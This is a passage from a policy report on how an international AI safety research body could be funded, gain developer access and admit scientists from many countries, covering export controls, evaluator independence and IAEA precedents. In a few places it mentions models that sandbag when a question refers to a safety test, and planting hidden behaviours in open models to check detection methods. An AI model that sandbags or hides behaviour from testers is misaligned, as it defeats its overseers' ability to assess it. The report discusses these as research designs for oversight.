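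The direct payments are less worrying than they sound because Accenture is so large. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal parts over five years, it would add $200 million a year to revenue of about $70 billion, or roughly 0.3 per cent, which Accenture could afford to lose. Faculty is far smaller, though, and its staff might feel less free to offend the client.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic funds Accenture directly, which fits poorly with that, but it doesn't present the arrangement as permanent. In the long term, it wants governments or a shared pool to provide the money, as it had already proposed in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

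#### If states paid

A research body funded by states could satisfy the letter's conditions from the start. Its scientists' salaries wouldn't depend on any developer, and it could spend three years on a question that no company wanted answered. To stay independent, it would also have to pay for computing power and model use, or at least limit how much of its budget came as gifts. Such gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic may make up as much as two-thirds of the British biosecurity lab's resources.

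Governments with large AI companies may not want findings that damage those companies, and other governments may want findings that justify restricting foreign rivals. CAISI's silence since the autumn shows that public money doesn't guarantee publication. A government can also stop paying. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, lost more than a fifth of its budget when the United States stopped paying its contribution in 2011. The founders could protect the body by committing money for several years at a time and capping each member's share.

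Developers could help fund the research body without gaining influence over it if governments charged them all a compulsory fee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises. A bank can't reduce its fee by complaining about an examiner, and the fee for AI developers should follow the same rule.

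### Meta and the 2020 election

Good publication terms and unpaid researchers still weren't enough in one of the largest collaborations between academics and a technology company. In 2020, Meta invited outside social scientists to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Meta covered the cost of the research, but the seventeen academics who took part accepted no pay from it. They registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content, and Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds.

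In one experiment, researchers replaced some users' usual algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. After three months, these users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had hardly changed. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

Michael Wagner, a political communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. In *Independence by Permission* (*Science*, 2023), he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the collaboration shouldn't be a model for others, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics had to rely on them to learn what they could ask for. Meta's choices about staff and workload also affected what got done.

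A later dispute showed why this mattered. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and co-authors pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election, during the feed experiment. The changes reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in that feed, which the experiment used for comparison, so the results might not apply at other times. Facebook had talked publicly about such measures, but readers needed to know how they affected the experiment.

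The AI equivalent would be a developer that changed a model's filters halfway through a study. Even with a log of such changes, the research body would need people who knew the developer's systems well enough to ask for the right things. The Meta academics had strong rights over their text, but they still worked with whatever Meta's employees showed them. This is a reason to place researchers at the developer rather than rely on remote access, and for the body to hire some former developer staff.

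### What developers have accepted so far

The precedents come from different companies, and most involve evaluation. Still, a research body can more easily ask a developer for a term that another developer has already accepted.

| Route | Accepted by at least one developer | Resisted | Not yet tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Publication of evaluations after company review, with the review disclosed | Publishing results from unreleased models without approval | A standing right to publish experiments on a closed model's internals |
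| Placement | Evaluators who control their conclusions, with narrow redactions they can challenge publicly | The same rights for newcomers, results on internal-only models, free contact with staff | A neutral judge of redactions, and redactions that expire |
| Secure enclave | A tester who keeps its questions secret and grades the answers itself | No known dispute over publication | White-box results cleared by a reviewer whom neither side employs |
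| Mandate | The EU Code's promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules | The Code itself, which Meta didn't sign | Open-ended research published after a regulator has ruled on redactions |

Anthropic has accepted the most useful term in the table, METR's right to publish without a veto. The research body should ask every developer for that right from its first day, and offer to accept narrower access in return if a company doesn't yet trust it. If a developer insists on approving early reports, the agreement could end that requirement after a set date or number of projects.

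A neutral judge of redactions would be worth pressing for next. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, an evaluator can complain in public that a cut was excessive, but nobody can restore the passage. A judge chosen by both sides could read the passage in private and decide whether publishing it would help a competitor or an attacker, and whether a range or a rounded figure would avoid the problem. If the developer missed the deadline for justifying the cut, the passage would stay in.

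## Whether researchers from many countries could be admitted

METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and so does Apollo's at OpenAI. A developer can vet six people one by one. An international research body might send scientists from thirty countries, including some that the developer's government distrusts. The right to publish without a veto, which METR won at Anthropic, would be of little use to a scientist who is legally barred from seeing the model.

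### When showing someone technology counts as an export

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export". Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who explains a controlled chip design to a French visitor is therefore treated as exporting it to France, and her employer needs a licence if sending the design there would require one.

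Whether a researcher needs a licence can depend on where they hold permanent residency, not just where they were born. In its FAQ, BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain. Showing him technology counts as a transfer to Britain, even if he is visiting Germany or the United States at the time. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could see whatever an American colleague could, while a Chinese citizen visiting from Beijing might need a licence.

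### What the rules say about models

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the list of controlled technology for the first time. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It also sorted countries into three tiers. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), countries in the upper two tiers received either an exemption from licensing or a presumption of approval.

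The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't repeal it. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies exporting weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule because it was still legally in effect. BIS repealed it on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

As of December 2026, the control list has no entry for model weights or for training methods as such, although Buchalter (2026), another law firm, warned in February that showing a foreign employee "certain AI model training parameters" might require permission. Unlisted technology seldom needs a licence when the recipient comes from a friendly country. Published weights fall outside the rules, so a body working on open models could hire researchers from any country.

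The same November rule tightened controls on chips, which could affect where the body puts its own building. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. They also need one to supply a data centre anywhere that provides remote computing equivalent to more than about 760 NVIDIA H100 chips to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because the threshold depends on the customer's headquarters, a Chinese scientist on the body's payroll wouldn't count towards it, but a Chinese partner company renting the body's chips would.

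### Ninety minutes' notice

BIS can also require a licence by writing to a single company, so the control list matters less than it seems. The US government used such a letter in June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. At first it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

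Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out how far the letter departed from earlier practice by treating the use of a model over the internet as a release of technology. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. A bill in Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it didn't already have that power. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

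The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, but it could send another such letter at any time. A remote interface therefore protects access for the body's foreign scientists less than it appears to. It keeps the weights in the United States, which addresses the older concern about exports, but it does not address the claim that using a model is itself an export.

On 26 June, four days before lifting the controls, the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government can therefore clear a named organisation along with its foreign staff, and the research body could ask for the same treatment in advance. That request would be harder to grant, since Anthropic described the organisations it could now supply as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure.

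Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect customers' nationality. In June it had to shut out everyone because it couldn't tell who was foreign. Next time it might be able to shut out only foreigners. Ordinary American customers would welcome that, but in a team of two Americans and four foreigners, the Americans could continue an experiment whose results their colleagues couldn't see.

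### Limits the companies set themselves

Developers also restrict who may use their models. OpenAI has blocked access to its API from China since July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing service to organisations more than 50 per cent owned by companies based in China or other places where it doesn't sell, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic said this was because a government could compel such owners to hand over data or help its intelligence services.

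A treaty body with thirty equal members would pass that test even if China were one of them, because no member would hold more than about 3 per cent. But if the body were a network of national centres, the Chinese centre would fail the test, and its staff couldn't use the interface from Beijing anyway. The body would need a written exception from each developer. Developers would more readily grant one for Chinese scientists who had moved to the body's headquarters and worked there under its rules.

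Being foreign hasn't by itself kept outside groups from getting access. Apollo was founded in London, and Faculty is a British business that Accenture bought. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the nationalities of the people it admitted, so these examples don't show how either company would treat a scientist from a country without close ties to the United States.

### What access has crossed borders

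Nine national governments and the European Union have an obvious way to share access through the network of AI safety institutes they founded in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom became coordinator when the network changed its name in December 2025, according to the UK government. Members met again in Seoul this year.

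The network has published the results of three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks |
| Published February 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
| Published July 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity |

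In the 2024 exercise, the three institutes met weekly and recorded every choice that might affect a score, such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. They also ran the tests on two software platforms. According to Singapore AISI, this let members see how differences in method affected the results. Research teams kept apart at five developers would need to coordinate and document their tests just as carefully before anyone could compare their results.

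None of this required access to anything secret, as anyone could download the Llama model. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, presents the agent exercise as a way to build better shared tests, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise gives its aim as refining best practice. The United States, whose companies make most of the closed frontier models, doesn't appear among the participants in the last two exercises.

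Governments have tested unreleased models together only in pairs. American and British testers worked jointly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, but each institute had its own relationship with the developers. No member of the network is known to have received a developer's unreleased model through another member, so experts from Kenya or Canada would have no precedent to cite if they asked to see one through the British institute. The White House briefly tried this autumn to delay Britain's own access, which suggests it would oppose such a request.

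Singapore's institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a hardware enclave. Because Google agreed to the test directly and the weights stayed hidden, the institute didn't need another government to pass anything on. The model was a small commercial one, but with this method a developer needs to place less trust in a tester from another country than it would with an open login.

### What rivals could study together

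China is the hardest case. American developers may refuse to deal with the body if it admits China, but leaving China out would exclude the scientists and developers of the only country besides the United States with many frontier models.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and co-authors, argues that whether rivals could work together depends on the kind of research. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to commit sabotage. The paper weighs these risks in four areas of technical safety and finds research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation.

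A verification mechanism lets people check a claim about an AI system without trusting whoever makes the claim. For example, a device could show whether a data centre is training a very large model but reveal nothing else about the work. Rivals can develop such a device together because each wants the other's to be reliable, and neither has to provide a frontier model. A protocol might set out when to halt a dangerous experiment or how to contain an escaped agent. It is mostly text, and a country gains little military advantage from reading it.

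Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to open to researchers from many countries. Bucknall and co-authors note that testing whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves information that bears on national security. A good set of questions about making a pathogen more transmissible reveals which steps its writers consider difficult. The techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model can also improve it for other purposes.

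Safety research has improved capabilities before. Training models on human ratings began largely as a way to make them follow people's intentions, and later helped make ChatGPT a product people wanted to use. A rival that learned of such a method from the body could gain a great deal without stealing any weights. A sandbagging detector, for example, would pose less risk, because it shows a developer what its model is hiding but doesn't obviously make the model more capable.

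Some of this risk may be worth accepting. An accident with a Chinese model could harm Americans, and vice versa, so each country benefits if the other's developers use good safety methods. Chinese developers are also more likely to adopt a method that Chinese scientists helped to test. This argument is strongest for methods that can be tested on open-weight models, because the body would not have to give away access or secrets. It does not give American developers a reason to show Chinese scientists an unreleased model.

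### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have at least agreed to talk about AI. After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

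Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. By early December, there was no public report that the AI dialogue had convened. The leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

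The dialogue may prove useful without helping the research body much. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way to report incidents, but no technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

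Bessent's phrase about best practices for testing matters most here because such practices fall within what Bucknall and co-authors call protocols. If American and Chinese officials agreed on how to test a model for sandbagging, a body with members from both countries could try the procedure on open models, and each country could then apply it to its own closed models at home.

### How the IAEA handles secrets with a mixed staff

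The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent inspectors of many nationalities into sensitive nuclear plants for decades. It carries out inspections rather than research, but it has also had to decide whom to let in.

Under the standard inspection agreement, a country approves each inspector individually. It can reject someone or withdraw its approval later, and the agency then proposes somebody else. If a country keeps refusing and this impedes inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board. A country can therefore control which individuals are admitted, but it can't openly reject the whole agency. Rejecting individuals can still damage inspections. In 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors who, by the agency's account, made up about a third of its most experienced people on Iran.

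The agency's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or take instructions from their own governments. A country can also insist that inspectors examine especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy goes to the agency's Vienna headquarters. These rules have made mixed-nationality inspection teams workable, though the agency's confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists on the day member governments receive them. These leaks are a reason for the research body to keep developers' secrets from its governing board as well as its junior staff.

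Some information is too dangerous to share with a team drawn from many countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, so the IAEA couldn't freely share weapon designs among its staff. When it investigated the former weapons programmes of Iraq and South Africa in the 1990s, it relied on experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons to examine the most sensitive material.

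From 1996 to 2002, the agency also worked with the United States and Russia on a technical solution, a way to check that sealed containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons. The measurements would reveal facts about the weapon's design, so engineers put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. The detector measured the plutonium inside the container, the barrier compared the results with agreed thresholds, and the inspector saw only a green or a red light. Prototypes worked, but the countries never put the system into use. A hardware enclave that returns one agreed score from a secret model works in much the same way.

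### Four ways to divide the work

A research body could deal with nationality in four main ways.

| Design | Who is left out | Depth of access a developer might allow | Why excluded members might doubt the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only allied countries join | China, Russia and probably most developing countries | Fairly deep | The findings come from one bloc |
| Anyone can join, but clearance decides what each scientist sees | Scientists whose governments can't vet them or whose clearance the developer's country won't accept | Deep for a few, shallow for most | Colleagues can't check what they aren't cleared to see |
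| Nationals of the developer's country do the sensitive work | Everyone else, at the sensitive stage | Deepest | One country's citizens control the evidence |
| All members use the same remote interface | Nobody on paper | Shallow | They can repeat the work, but only through what the developer shows them |

#### Allied members only

An alliance needs a list of allies. The last American attempt at one, the AI Diffusion Rule, caused trouble. Its top tier of 18 partners left out Poland and Luxembourg, which belong to the EU and have since co-founded EFAI, as well as Kenya and Singapore, which belong to the network of national institutes. A body that used that list would offend friendly governments from the start.

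Countries outside the body would be most suspicious of findings that suited its members, such as a report that Chinese models were unusually dangerous. They would have less reason to doubt a report that embarrassed an American company. The body could reduce this suspicion by publishing its methods and demonstrating them on open models, so that scientists in Beijing or Delhi could repeat that part of the work.

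#### Tiers of clearance

NATO uses tiered security clearances. Each member country vets its own people, and the others accept the result. A research body could tier its projects in the same way, letting all staff work on open models but only those with clearance do white-box work on current models. A Kenyan scientist without clearance could design an experiment for a cleared colleague to run.

Requiring each researcher to have a clearance would exclude individuals instead of whole countries, which is an advantage if the body wants broad membership. But it could create two classes of scientist, because the cleared ones would get the best problems and publications. It also wouldn't remove the legal barrier, since a clearance from Kenya or even the UK doesn't replace an American export licence if one is required.

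#### Sensitive work by the developer's own nationals

If only Americans worked on American models, the export rules on foreign nationals would hardly matter, but the body would have trouble remaining international. A permanent presence at five developers would take about 45 people, nine at each. If four of the developers were American, 36 of the 45 people would have to be American.

Foreign members who couldn't see the evidence could still test the American team's methods. They could plant hidden behaviours in several copies of an open model, leave other copies alone, and ask the American team to identify the altered ones. A good score would show that the method worked and that the team could use it, but not that the team reported honestly on the secret model. To check those reports, the foreign members could write a test for the secret model in advance and have a hardware enclave run it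 and sign the result, so that nobody on the American team could change the score unnoticed.

#### One interface for everyone

Giving every member the same access is the easiest design to defend politically, and it would let any member repeat another's experiments. But a developer would probably set the limits to suit the member it trusted least. If China were a member, the developer might not give anyone activations from a current model. The June order also shows that the US government could cut off every foreign member at once while leaving American members connected.

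The body could recover some of the lost depth by combining this interface with a small cleared team. Suppose the team finds a pattern in a model's activations suggesting that the model sandbags whenever a question mentions a safety test. The team can't show its colleagues the activations, but it can tell them that the model should do worse on questions that mention a test than on otherwise identical questions that don't. Scientists in all thirty countries could check that prediction through the ordinary interface the same week. A finding about the developer's training records might not lead to any prediction that outsiders could test.
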